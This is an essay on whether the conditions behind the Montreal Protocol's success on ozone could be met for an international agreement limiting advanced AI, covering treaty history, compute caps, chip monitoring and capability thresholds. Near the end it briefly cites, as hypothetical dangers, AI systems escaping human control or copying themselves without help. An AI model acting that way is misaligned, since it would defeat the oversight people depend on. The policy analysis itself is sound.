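# Whether the conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success could be met for advanced AI

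## How the ozone treaty worked and what is credited with its success

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states stopped making and using nearly all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, a thin band of gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Diplomats and historians commonly rank it as the most successful environmental treaty ever. People who want states to limit advanced AI (general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's best) often cite it as proof that such an agreement is possible. How much it proves depends on why the treaty worked and whether the same reasons hold for AI.

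### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The main chemicals at issue were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which chemists developed in the late 1920s to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants. By the mid-1970s, CFCs had become the usual coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners, the propellant in spray cans, a solvent for cleaning electronic parts and the gas used to expand plastic foam, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. A related family of chemicals, the halons, went into fire extinguishers.

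Benedick (2005), who had been the treaty's chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the scientific warning about ozone came in two steps. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone theorised that free chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, but scientists believed that very little chlorine was there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that CFCs could carry it there. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases the chlorine. The chlorine survives each reaction with ozone and can react again, more than 100,000 times by the estimate IISD gives.

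Before anyone had observed CFCs destroying ozone in the atmosphere, consumers in North America and Scandinavia boycotted CFC spray cans, and the United States, Canada, Japan and several Nordic countries then banned or restricted them. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues) shows that emissions grew steadily until 1975, then stayed flat for about nine years rather than falling, because producers made up for the lost spray-can sales by promoting new uses. Emissions then rose quickly from 1985 to 1987.

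In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which required them to cooperate on research and take "appropriate" measures but did not specify the measures. That year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped about 40 percent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". American and Japanese satellites had been passing over it, but their software discarded readings so far below the expected range. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, which began to collapse only once the chlorine concentration passed about two parts per billion.

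Formal negotiations on cuts opened in late 1986. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls, and Benedick recalls that his team came across an official Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The American industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had already changed its position and accepted international controls in September 1986. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, attributes this change to commercial interest, since American firms expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones.

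### What the states agreed

The original treaty text, which Britain published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers eight chemicals by name: five CFCs and three halons. Each has an "ozone depleting potential" (ODP), its destructive power relative to CFC-11. A state works out its consumption of each group by weighting and adding:

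consumption = sum over chemicals of ODP × (production + imports − exports)

CFC-113 has an ozone depletion potential (ODP) of 0.8, and CFC-115 has an ODP of 0.6. Since the limit applied to the group's total, a state could begin with whichever CFC was cheapest to give up. From the middle of 1989, a state's CFC consumption could not exceed its 1986 level. The limit fell to 80 percent of that level in July 1993 and 50 percent in July 1998. Production had to follow the same schedule, with a small allowance for supplying developing countries. The treaty also froze halons but did not require states to cut them.

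Article 4 restricted trade with states that did not join the treaty. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports from their own consumption, so the exports counted against their limits. The parties also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-parties, and to study whether they could do the same with goods made using CFCs but not containing them. A non-party could avoid the import bans by providing data that showed it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

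Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per head could put off each step by ten years. The richer parties promised to help them find and pay for alternatives, but in 1987 they did not say how much they would pay or set up a body to distribute the money. A meeting in London in 1990 created what is now the Multilateral Fund. A committee of 14 states runs the fund. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the committee sent back every work programme the implementing agencies had submitted because it found them confusing and overlapping.

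The treaty's first cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, but it succeeded because it included a procedure for tightening it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. For chemicals already on the list, two-thirds of the parties can vote to speed up the cuts, provided the majority meets a further requirement (at first, that it account for at least half of the parties' combined consumption). The new schedule binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. Through these votes, the parties turned the 50 percent cut in CFCs due at the end of the 1990s into a full phase-out by 1996 in industrialised countries. Amendments lengthened the list from eight chemicals to more than 90, including HCFCs, a less harmful family that industry had introduced to replace CFCs. In 2016 the parties added the next replacement, HFCs, which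 do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

Countries joined the Montreal Protocol gradually. The United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, the official record of signatures and ratifications, lists 24 states and the European Economic Community as signing on the first day, 16 September 1987, and 46 signatories in all. The treaty required only eleven ratifications to take effect, provided they covered two-thirds of world consumption. When it took effect on 1 January 1989, 29 states and the Community had ratified it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Ratification became universal on 16 September 2009, when Timor-Leste became the 196th party (UNEP, *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification*, 2009). There are now 198 parties.

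Production of the listed chemicals has since fallen by nearly 100 percent, despite illegal CFC-11 emissions in the 2010s. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica, the slowest part to heal, to recover around 2066. IISD credits the ozone treaties with preventing 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths by 2100 in the United States alone.

### The conditions behind the success

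Scholars and negotiators have proposed several success conditions, features of the ozone case that made agreement or compliance possible. Some were in place when negotiations began, but others hardly existed in 1987 and developed later, partly because of the treaty. A comparison that assumes all of them were present from the start will make any new problem look hopeless.

| Success condition | In September 1987 | Afterwards |
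|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies in a few countries made most CFCs | Parties had to discourage exports of production technology to outsiders |
| A substitute | Available for spray cans, missing for most other uses | Most arrived after the signing |
| A precisely listed controlled item | Eight named chemicals | More than 90 |
| Physical signals | Instruments could detect gases in parts per trillion | Each party also reports its production and trade every year |
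| Scientific agreement | A shared international assessment, with no proof of ozone loss outside Antarctica | Proof within six months; expert panels report at least every four years |
| Time for correction | Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions | Repeated tightening by vote |
| Moderate cost | Industry predicted high costs | Costs came out well below the predictions |
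| A gain for leading states acting alone | American estimates put the benefits of controls far above the costs | Trade limits and the fund gave other states reasons to join |

Here, a physical signal means a trace that outsiders can measure without the cooperation of the party being checked. Air samples provide one, but the treaty's reporting system does not, because each state counts its own tonnes of ozone-depleting substances.

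People misunderstand the role of substitutes more often than any other factor in the table. DeSombre calls it a mistaken assumption that substitutes were already available in 1987 and made the negotiations easy. For most uses, producers had stopped looking for them, and the prospect of regulation led them to resume their research.

Proof of harm also came after the treaty was signed, but the treaty did little to produce it. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported measured ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere and tied CFCs and halons to the Antarctic hole. The expedition behind much of the Antarctic evidence was already in the field while negotiators were settling the last compromises in Montreal. A condition for success can therefore be met after an agreement is signed without the agreement having caused it, and designers of a new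 treaty cannot count on that happening.

### What mattered most

Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, observes that historians and policy analysts may have argued over the Montreal Protocol more than over any other environmental success. Benedick calls science and scientists "the indispensable element" and credits the common body of data they produced. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had spent more than a year on a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, so governments whose positions seemed irreconcilable could at least argue from the same numbers. By his own account, the facts were not yet settled, since thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes and most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly. He therefore claims less for science than the popular story does, in which scientists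 reached certainty before politicians acted. Pielke also questions that sequence.

The economist Scott Barrett credits incentives instead. In *Environment and Statecraft*, he argues that states usually care about their own interests, so a treaty succeeds only if it changes their incentives. He thinks the Protocol did this through the trade limits and the fund. The standard example is India, which was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and the parties promised payments for phasing the chemicals out. Jehn, in a June 2026 blog post summarising Barrett's later work, adds that the trade limits gave states more reason to join as the main producers signed, because a state outside the treaty could then hardly buy the chemicals at all.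 Barrett does not think trade restrictions would work in every treaty, and in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) he warns that restrictions strong enough to work in a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

DeSombre credits much of the treaty's success to the tightening procedure and to rules that let industry profit from the change, and some of it to good fortune. The chemicals were specific and man-made, their uses were fairly contained, and the scientific doubts were easier to settle than those around most global problems. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) stresses American leadership, citing the early US ban on most CFC aerosols and the country's role well before the talks began.

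It is also uncertain whether the treaty caused the decline in these chemicals. Most rich countries phased them out faster than the Protocol required, which could mean that it demanded little of them or that they would have quit anyway. DeSombre cites a 1993 study by Edward Parson, a historian of the regime, for the second possibility. Andersen and colleagues report that leading companies had begun "impressive reductions" before the treaty took effect. DeSombre responds that industry would never have rebuilt its processes without the prospect of international regulation, and the timing supports her, since emissions were rising steeply until the treaty was signed.

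Much of this disagreement arises because people are explaining different events. The trade limits cannot account for the first 24 signatures, because a ban on trade with outsiders has little force until a large bloc has joined. The scientific assessment and the interests of American industry explain those signatures better. The trade limits and the fund better explain why China and India joined. Both countries stayed out despite the striking scientific findings of 1988, and joined after the import ban had begun and the parties had agreed on the fund. Because those two measures came within months of each other, their timing does not show whether the threat of lost trade or the money mattered more.

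### How to judge a condition for AI

Given the ozone history, we should ask whether each condition holds for AI today and, if it does not, whether an agreement could bring it about. There are three possible verdicts: the condition already holds, it does not hold but an agreement could bring it about, or it does not hold and an agreement could not bring it about.

- **Met:** the condition holds for AI as things stand in late 2026, with no new agreement.
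- **Could be made true:** it does not hold now, but there is an identifiable step, technical, legal or diplomatic, that states could take to make it hold, and some evidence that the step would work.
- **Not met:** it does not hold, and nobody has shown a workable way to change that.

In early 1987, the condition that there be few CFC producers would have counted as "met", and the condition that there be substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration would have counted as "could be made true". For fossil fuels, the condition on trade limits would count as "not met". Jehn notes that fossil carbon is part of almost everything that countries trade, which leaves no narrow class of goods to restrict.

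The middle verdict, that a condition could be made true, is easy to abuse because an optimist could apply it to almost anything. The ozone case suggests a stricter standard. Producers resumed work on substitutes because they expected regulation. They expected it partly because American law already allowed the government to restrict CFCs on a reasonable expectation of harm, without proof. That pressure existed before the treaty. A proposal for AI fails this standard if it relies on an agreement to create a condition that must exist before the agreement can be made.

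The Protocol is also a single case, and it had all of these advantages to some degree, so its history cannot show which of them a treaty could do without. If AI fails a test, an AI agreement may still be possible, but its advocates will have to argue for it on grounds other than the ozone precedent.

### How frontier AI models are made

An AI agreement would cover something very different from a gas. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, called parameters or "weights". The weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model pieces of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of repetitions, the model can write, program and answer questions. Developers then usually train it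 further on tasks where software or people can score the result. Frontier developers, the companies or state bodies able to train a model near the best in the world, do this on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months in data centres. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is six operations per weight per piece of text, so a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The 400 billion weights would fit on one ordinary hard drive, and if the developer publishes them, which makes the model open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it.

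## What people mean when they call for a Montreal Protocol for AI

People who invoke the ozone treaty in arguments about AI mean at least four different things. Some mean only that states can cooperate to restrict a profitable technology. Others want a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general aims and leaves the binding rules to later agreements called protocols. A third group wants states to phase out a dangerous kind of AI as they phased out CFCs, and a fourth wants to copy particular tools, such as the limits on trade with countries outside the treaty. These positions depend on the ozone record to very different degrees, and it is easy to defend the modest one and then argue as if that had also established a more ambitious one.

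| Claim | Success conditions it depends on |
|---|---|
| States can cooperate to restrict a technology | Almost none, since one real case is enough |
| AI needs a framework convention with protocols added later | Time for correction, and enough scientific agreement to keep states negotiating |
| States should phase out a dangerous item | Nearly all: a listed item, few producers, a substitute, physical signals, scientific agreement, time, moderate cost and a gain for the leading states |
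| States should copy a particular tool | Whatever that tool relies on. Trade limits, for example, need a narrow class of goods that outsiders want and a large bloc of members |

### That cooperation is possible at all

The plainest version of this claim comes from *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. The podcast is produced by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. The hosts interview Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why the ozone hole had formed. They hope her story will break "the spell we're under of inevitability", the belief that nobody can change the course AI is on. In the accompanying newsletter, *From Ozone to AI*, the Center calls inevitability one of the most dangerous myths about the future.

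The Montreal Protocol refutes the claim that states never restrain a profitable technology, but it is little evidence of how likely they are to restrain AI. The Center also overstates its example by claiming on its episode page that representatives of all 198 countries signed in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Most of those countries joined later. The difference matters to anyone hoping to repeat the feat, because a treaty that starts with a couple of dozen willing states and grows is much less daunting to attempt than one that needs every state at once.

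A Canadian campaign page, *The Godfathers of AI, on the record*, asks Parliament to convene an emergency summit on AI governance. It cites the ozone talks of 1987 and the landmine treaty of 1997 as occasions when Canada took a stand and the biggest powers could not. This is wrong about ozone. Canada hosted the talks and had restricted spray cans early, but the United States was among the governments pushing hardest for controls. The ozone talks are therefore a weak precedent for a middle power that wants to act because the two leading AI states will not.

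Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a global halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field. His talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), lists the ozone treaty beside the nuclear arms control agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He wants his audience to conclude that states have done similar things "to some extent", so that nobody dismisses AI governance out of hand. But he is more careful with the precedent, and cautions against inferring that such a treaty would be normal or that anyone fully knows how to make it work.

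### A framework first, protocols later

The fullest proposal of this kind is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It proposes that states first agree on objectives, principles and a regular conference of the parties, and leave most new institutions to later protocols so that the first agreement comes quickly. Its examples of framework conventions are the UN treaties on climate change and organised crime. The ozone treaties have the same structure, with the Vienna Convention of 1985 as the framework and the Montreal Protocol setting the binding rules.

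The first version of the Montreal Protocol already required a 50 percent cut in CFCs, so people who cite it as proof that a treaty can start almost empty have picked the wrong treaty. The earlier Vienna Convention fits that description better. The hosts of *Your Undivided Attention* call the Protocol a "skeleton" that later agreements filled out, and Solomon recalls its first version as little more than a freeze on production.

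Solomon's account does support the framework approach in another way. When the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 and added HFCs to the treaty, she saw hardly any popular demand for the change because most people did not know about it. But industry and environmental groups both wanted it, the procedure already existed, and in 2022 even a divided US Senate ratified the amendment by the required two-thirds majority. States can extend a working treaty without stirring up public alarm each time. But Solomon also points out that the UN climate convention began the same way, as an agreement to start talking in the hope of later cuts. The two treaties have the same design but have had very different results, so the design cannot explain the ozone treaty's success.

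For AI the difficulty is speed. The ozone parties took two and a half years to get from the framework to the first binding cuts, and more than ten to reach a full phase-out of CFCs in industrialised countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think that AI systems posing global-scale risks could appear within a few years, though they consider this unlikely. They want a first protocol on public safety as soon as possible, alongside the convention or soon after it. That protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

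- States could regulate systems of negligible global risk however they liked.
- Systems of manageable risk would need a licence issued to common international standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could build and run systems with a higher but still tolerable risk.
- Nobody could build systems of unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

The top tier is a ban, and the protocol would also set up an agency to check compliance. The proposal therefore makes the most demanding claim of the four, even though it looks like a modest framework. By the proposal's own account, much of the technology for detecting how people use computing power is not ready. Accepting the convention does not by itself give a reader reason to think the ban would work.

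### Phasing out a dangerous item

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cite the CFC phase-out as a precedent for a worldwide moratorium on training advanced AI anywhere except in one international laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The ozone negotiators had such a warning in the Antarctic ozone hole. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published in Persuasion in June 2026, also calls for a prohibition, on the grounds that no technical solution in sight would keep humans in control of such systems.

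In the 2026 essay *The Architecture of the Threshold*, Alex Baxter draws the closest parallel between AI and CFCs. Baxter argues that governments could regulate CFCs in the 1980s because they could measure production, and that they could now regulate AI through the supply of high-end computing power, which is physical, finite, expensive and concentrated in a few places. A treaty "modelled on the Montreal Protocol" would set a verifiable compute cap, which forbids training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute. Scher's group has drafted a treaty built around such a cap.

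Capping compute is less like capping CFCs than it looks. CFCs did damage when they were released, regardless of who made them or why. Chips do no damage by themselves and most of what people run on them is harmless, so capping compute is more like rationing the chlorine that a chemical plant buys. Old refrigerators kept leaking CFCs after production stopped, but the supply left in them could not grow, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model.

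Baxter acknowledges two other problems. The first is enforcement, which any serious version has to address directly because owners can hide computing clusters and unwilling states may defect. The second is that if superintelligence could cure diseases, delay would prolong suffering that people might have avoided. Baxter replies that every company in the race already claims to be the responsible one, and that nobody can check this without an outside standard. The parties to the ozone treaty faced a much milder form of this choice, because other chemicals could keep food cold. The phase-out claim therefore depends heavily on whether AI has a substitute that delivers most of the value without the danger.

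### Copying particular tools

Someone can doubt that AI resembles CFCs and still think the treaty had good mechanisms. Josephine Schwab, who writes for both climate-governance and AI-safety readers, draws three practical lessons from it. One is to make capability thresholds legally binding, so that developers may release a model only after it passes certain tests. Schwab sees the pre-release tests run by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, as a foundation for this, and argues that the Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators.

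The Montreal Protocol only partly worked that way. Its closest equivalent to what Schwab has in mind is the set of ozone-depleting potentials that scientists worked out, but a government could count its tonnes of CFCs without settling how much ozone had already been lost. A capability threshold requires more of science, because the test itself has to detect the danger. Schwab concedes that the pace of frontier AI development has made such benchmarks hard to set.

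Schwab's next lesson is that a treaty should penalize states that leave. On this view, the Paris climate agreement failed partly because states could leave without penalty, whereas the Protocol restricted trade with states outside it. An AI treaty might similarly use conditions on market access, or legal liability. The conditions for this to work are fairly clear. Members must control something that outsiders want, there must be enough members for their refusal to hurt, and outsiders must believe that the members will carry out the threat. Barrett's worry about trade restrictions in a climate treaty applies here too, because cutting a large economy off from AI markets would also hurt the states that did it. The remaining lesson is that AI-safety groups should borrow the trust and parliamentary access that climate groups have spent decades building. This would be reasonable advice even if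 the ozone treaty had never existed, and it doesn't depend on any of the conditions behind that treaty's success.

The Multilateral Fund, which Solomon credits with persuading developing countries to join, is another obvious feature to copy. Both the CIGI and the MAGIC proposals offer poorer states a share in the benefits of AI, which would serve the same purpose. But the fund covers extra costs that are fairly easy to calculate, such as the difference in price between a refrigerator that uses CFCs and one that does not. A state that gives up building advanced AI forgoes an unknown gain, so no committee could calculate the compensation with nearly as much confidence.

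Supporters of a ban do not necessarily welcome these tools as a first step. The Persuasion essay says that pre-deployment evaluations and export controls fall far short of what the threat requires, because the companies would still be free to build superintelligence.

### Whether ozone was an easy case

The most common objection to these calls is that ozone was an easy problem. In 2024 a short post celebrating the treaty's 37th anniversary appeared in Tom Dlal's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on global risks. One commenter replied that people misread the treaty as an encouraging sign for climate, AI and biosecurity, when it was "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve". The commenter's reasons were that the industry was heavily concentrated, there were very few production plants, and technological substitution was very easy.

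A commenter in the thread replied that protecting the ozone layer still took a joint decision and international cooperation. The commenter argued that AI is concentrated too, in a handful of laboratories in one country, and that a government could fairly easily pause them for a while, though that might not make AI safe. The commenter also thought successes worth studying even where the parallels are thin, because people underrate what political will can do. The point about concentration is reasonable, though how far it holds in 2026 depends on how many laboratories there are now and where. The reply does not address substitution, where the objection is strongest.

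Substitution looks "very easy" partly in hindsight, though. Solomon, like DeSombre, denies that the chemical companies had alternatives ready, but some replacements turned out to be very simple. Lemon juice and water, for example, worked pretty well for cleaning basic electronics. So the sceptic should say that a substitute could be found, but that nobody could be sure of this in 1987. That objection still stands, but it doesn't prove that a similar agreement for AI is hopeless, because it leaves open whether anything comparable can be found for AI.

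Solomon is warier than her hosts of applying the ozone example to AI. When they bring up "something like a Montreal Protocol for AI", she says that she is no AI expert but that there "may be a big difference". Americans voluntarily turned away from spray cans, and she does not know whether anything would have happened on ozone if they had not. By her figures, spray cans once accounted for three-quarters of the world's CFC use, so shoppers could do a lot by not buying them. The manufacturers feared losing market share, then realised that they might gain by selling something else, and no single product mattered enough for them to insist on keeping it. She thinks AI companies stand to make enormous amounts of money, so the public would probably have to push harder. She also tells the hosts that their fear of AI reflects values that other people may not share, and that AI is so new that people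 have nothing to compare it with.

She attributes the ozone success to the threat being personal (skin cancer), perceptible (the measured drop in ozone over Antarctica) and open to practical solutions. One host agrees that AI does not yet feel personal to enough people and suggests that AI companions, chatbots that users treat as friends or partners, might change that. But public anger about companions would most likely lead to rules about companions, and would not obviously lead to a limit on training more capable models.

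Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is one and a half orders of magnitude, or some thirty times, larger than the CFC industry was. He puts the CFC market at on the order of $10 billion around the time of the treaty and notes that the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a company's value reflects many years of expected profit. He adds that people do not yet universally regard AI as dangerous and that the same improvements make it both more useful and more dangerous. But he argues that, while nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its rivals, a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builders along with everyone else. The more confident governments were of this, the stronger their selfish reason to stop would be.

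The objection that ozone was an easy problem therefore weakens the phase-out claim most. It barely weakens the claim that cooperation is possible, because an easy case proves that as well as a hard one does, although an easy case is a poor guide to how likely cooperation is.

### One proposal under all four heads

The MAGIC paper shows how the claims get mixed. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that only a single international laboratory be allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, and suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example needs about 36 times that much. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block training runs above the threshold, and would refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

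One paper's conclusion cites the CFC phase-out, the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the international rules on medicine patents as evidence that countries have come together to restrict dangerous technologies and share the benefits of safe ones. The CFC phase-out is good evidence that such cooperation is at least possible. The Manhattan Project is much weaker evidence, because it shows a government keeping a secret from its rivals rather than reaching an agreement with them.

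MAGIC has no framework stage, and its moratorium would take effect immediately, without the years of rising cuts that the ozone treaty allowed. It would still need a way to tighten its limits, as that treaty had, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. MAGIC's proposers expect to have to lower the compute threshold over time, but they do not propose a voting rule or say whether a lower threshold would bind a state that objected to it. Under the ozone treaty, a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on chemicals already listed binds all parties, including those that objected.

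As a phase-out, the plan meets some of the ozone conditions better than others. Chips are physical objects, cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run, and one expert cited in the paper estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute. The plan is weakest on the need for a substitute. In the paper's account, the world replaced CFCs with safer HFCs, and the AI counterpart would be systems designed so that people can understand them and keep them within bounds. Manufacturers who switched to HFCs could still sell refrigerators, but the three admit that they lack substantial evidence for such AI designs and that the ones they mention could not compete with today's kind of model given more compute. MAGIC would also keep developing the dangerous technology under guard, which has no parallel in the ozone treaty.

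The Protocol's import ban cut producers who stayed outside off from customers. MAGIC's export controls resemble that ban, but they would restrict outsiders' access to equipment instead. That would give a determined outsider a reason to build its own chip industry, and the controls would have to stay effective until it gave up.

Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave political feasibility aside, but they imagine the United States and a few other countries adopting national moratoria that later grow into a treaty. This would be unilateral restraint, a limit that a state adopts even if no other state does. The early American ban on most CFC spray cans is a precedent, but American shoppers could already buy substitutes such as roll-on deodorant. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain what the comparable substitute would be for a government deciding whether to stop its own AI companies.

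## Defining what would be controlled

The Montreal Protocol limits a list of specific molecules, and its consumption formula combines their amounts into a single weighted total. One of these molecules, CFC-11, has one carbon atom, one fluorine atom and three chlorine atoms. Any competent laboratory can tell whether a cylinder contains it, regardless of who owns the cylinder or what they plan to do with the gas.

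Suppose a state makes 120 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 10 and exports 30, and also imports 50 tonnes of CFC-113. It has consumed 120 + 10 − 30 = 100 tonnes of CFC-11, which has an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, at 0.8:

100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 weighted tonnes

If the state's 1986 figure was also 140, the original 50 percent cut would have set its limit at 70. The state could have met that limit by cutting 70 tonnes of CFC-11 and keeping all its CFC-113, since 30 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 70. Other combinations of cuts could also have met it, with much the same effect on the ozone layer.

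An AI agreement would have to define the controlled item clearly enough for developers and officials to tell what the rule covers. Limiting that item would have to limit the harm, and the same limit would have to still work years later. The main candidates are training compute, chips, model capabilities, and the ways people use models.

### Training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban AI training using more than 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is another draft treaty that sets its ban at the same figure, but its other rules differ. The European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold, which triggers closer regulation rather than a ban. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello,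 2026) points out that this threshold is a proxy and does not measure what a model can do.

| Text | Training compute above | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft | 10²¹ operations | Developers and users must show that they follow safety rules |
| Miotti's draft | 10²⁴ | States ban development, transfer, possession and use |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
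| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²³, for further training of an existing model | States ban the run |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²⁴ | States ban the run |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "high impact capabilities" |

The 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is above every threshold in the table.

Compute is a clear measure. A developer can estimate a training run's total before starting, from the size of the model and the amount of data, so a government can stop the run before the model exists. Miotti counts 32-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in 32 binary digits), but his definition has no rule for converting runs that use shorter numbers, which chips process faster. Scher and colleagues convert everything to 16-bit operations, or count the operations as performed if that total is higher. The figure of 10²⁴ therefore means different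 things in the two drafts, although negotiators could settle this quickly.

Models that already exist are harder to deal with. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each by mid-2025, and many of these are open-weight. Their draft accepts that nobody can stop people from using these models and bans only further training above a separate limit of 10²³ operations. Miotti would forbid even possessing such a model, which would now outlaw files on many private hard drives. The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but let people keep the refrigerators they already had.

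The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is careful but unclear about runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Its articles require written approval from inspectors of both countries, but their commentary describes this rule as "reporting but not approval". Anyone assessing an agreement of this kind should go by the articles.

Compute does less well on how closely it tracks the danger. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and Scher and colleagues think growth in compute has driven recent progress more than anything else. But they say they would rather limit capabilities, and that they use compute because it is available and easy to measure. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they add that nobody knows at what scale of training dangerous capabilities would appear, so they deliberately set the cap low. Their draft also lets a technical body exempt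 self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above the cap. The draft needs such exemptions because a compute cap counts every operation equally, whatever the model is learning, whereas the Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential.

### Chips

An agreement could instead control the hardware. Scher and colleagues propose this alongside their compute cap. They measure chips by speed in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any group of chips faster in total than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Two standard servers with eight H100s each could stay outside the system, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

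The chip limit reinforces the compute cap, because someone with an unmonitored cluster could in principle break the cap, but only very slowly. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for requiring approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

AI chips are harder to list than chemicals because, according to Scher and colleagues, no clear line separates them from other chips. Their draft therefore covers any advanced chips that someone could set up to train or run AI. This avoids arguments about labels but includes hardware that people bought for other work. The draft counts chips as a group if they share a site, work on a task together, or have a connection above 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than ordinary internet service. A group of chips is less clearly defined than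 a tonne of gas, but the definition is clear enough for an inspector to count the chips.

Chips are a less direct indicator of danger than training compute. The same cluster can train a banned model one month and run an approved one the next, so the draft also requires inspectors to establish how the chips are being used. Detecting this is much harder than defining the chips.

### What a model can do

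Limiting capabilities would address the danger most directly. If the fear is that AI will help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control, the natural rule forbids systems that can do those things. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives examples of what such a rule might cover, including a system that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a stated level of skill. The limit would not loosen as algorithms improved, because it would apply to what a system can do rather than to what is used to build it.

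The obstacle is defining superintelligence clearly. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody can safely test for. Their draft therefore creates a legal presumption that any unauthorised development breaking the compute and training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the capability definition then depends on the number of operations.

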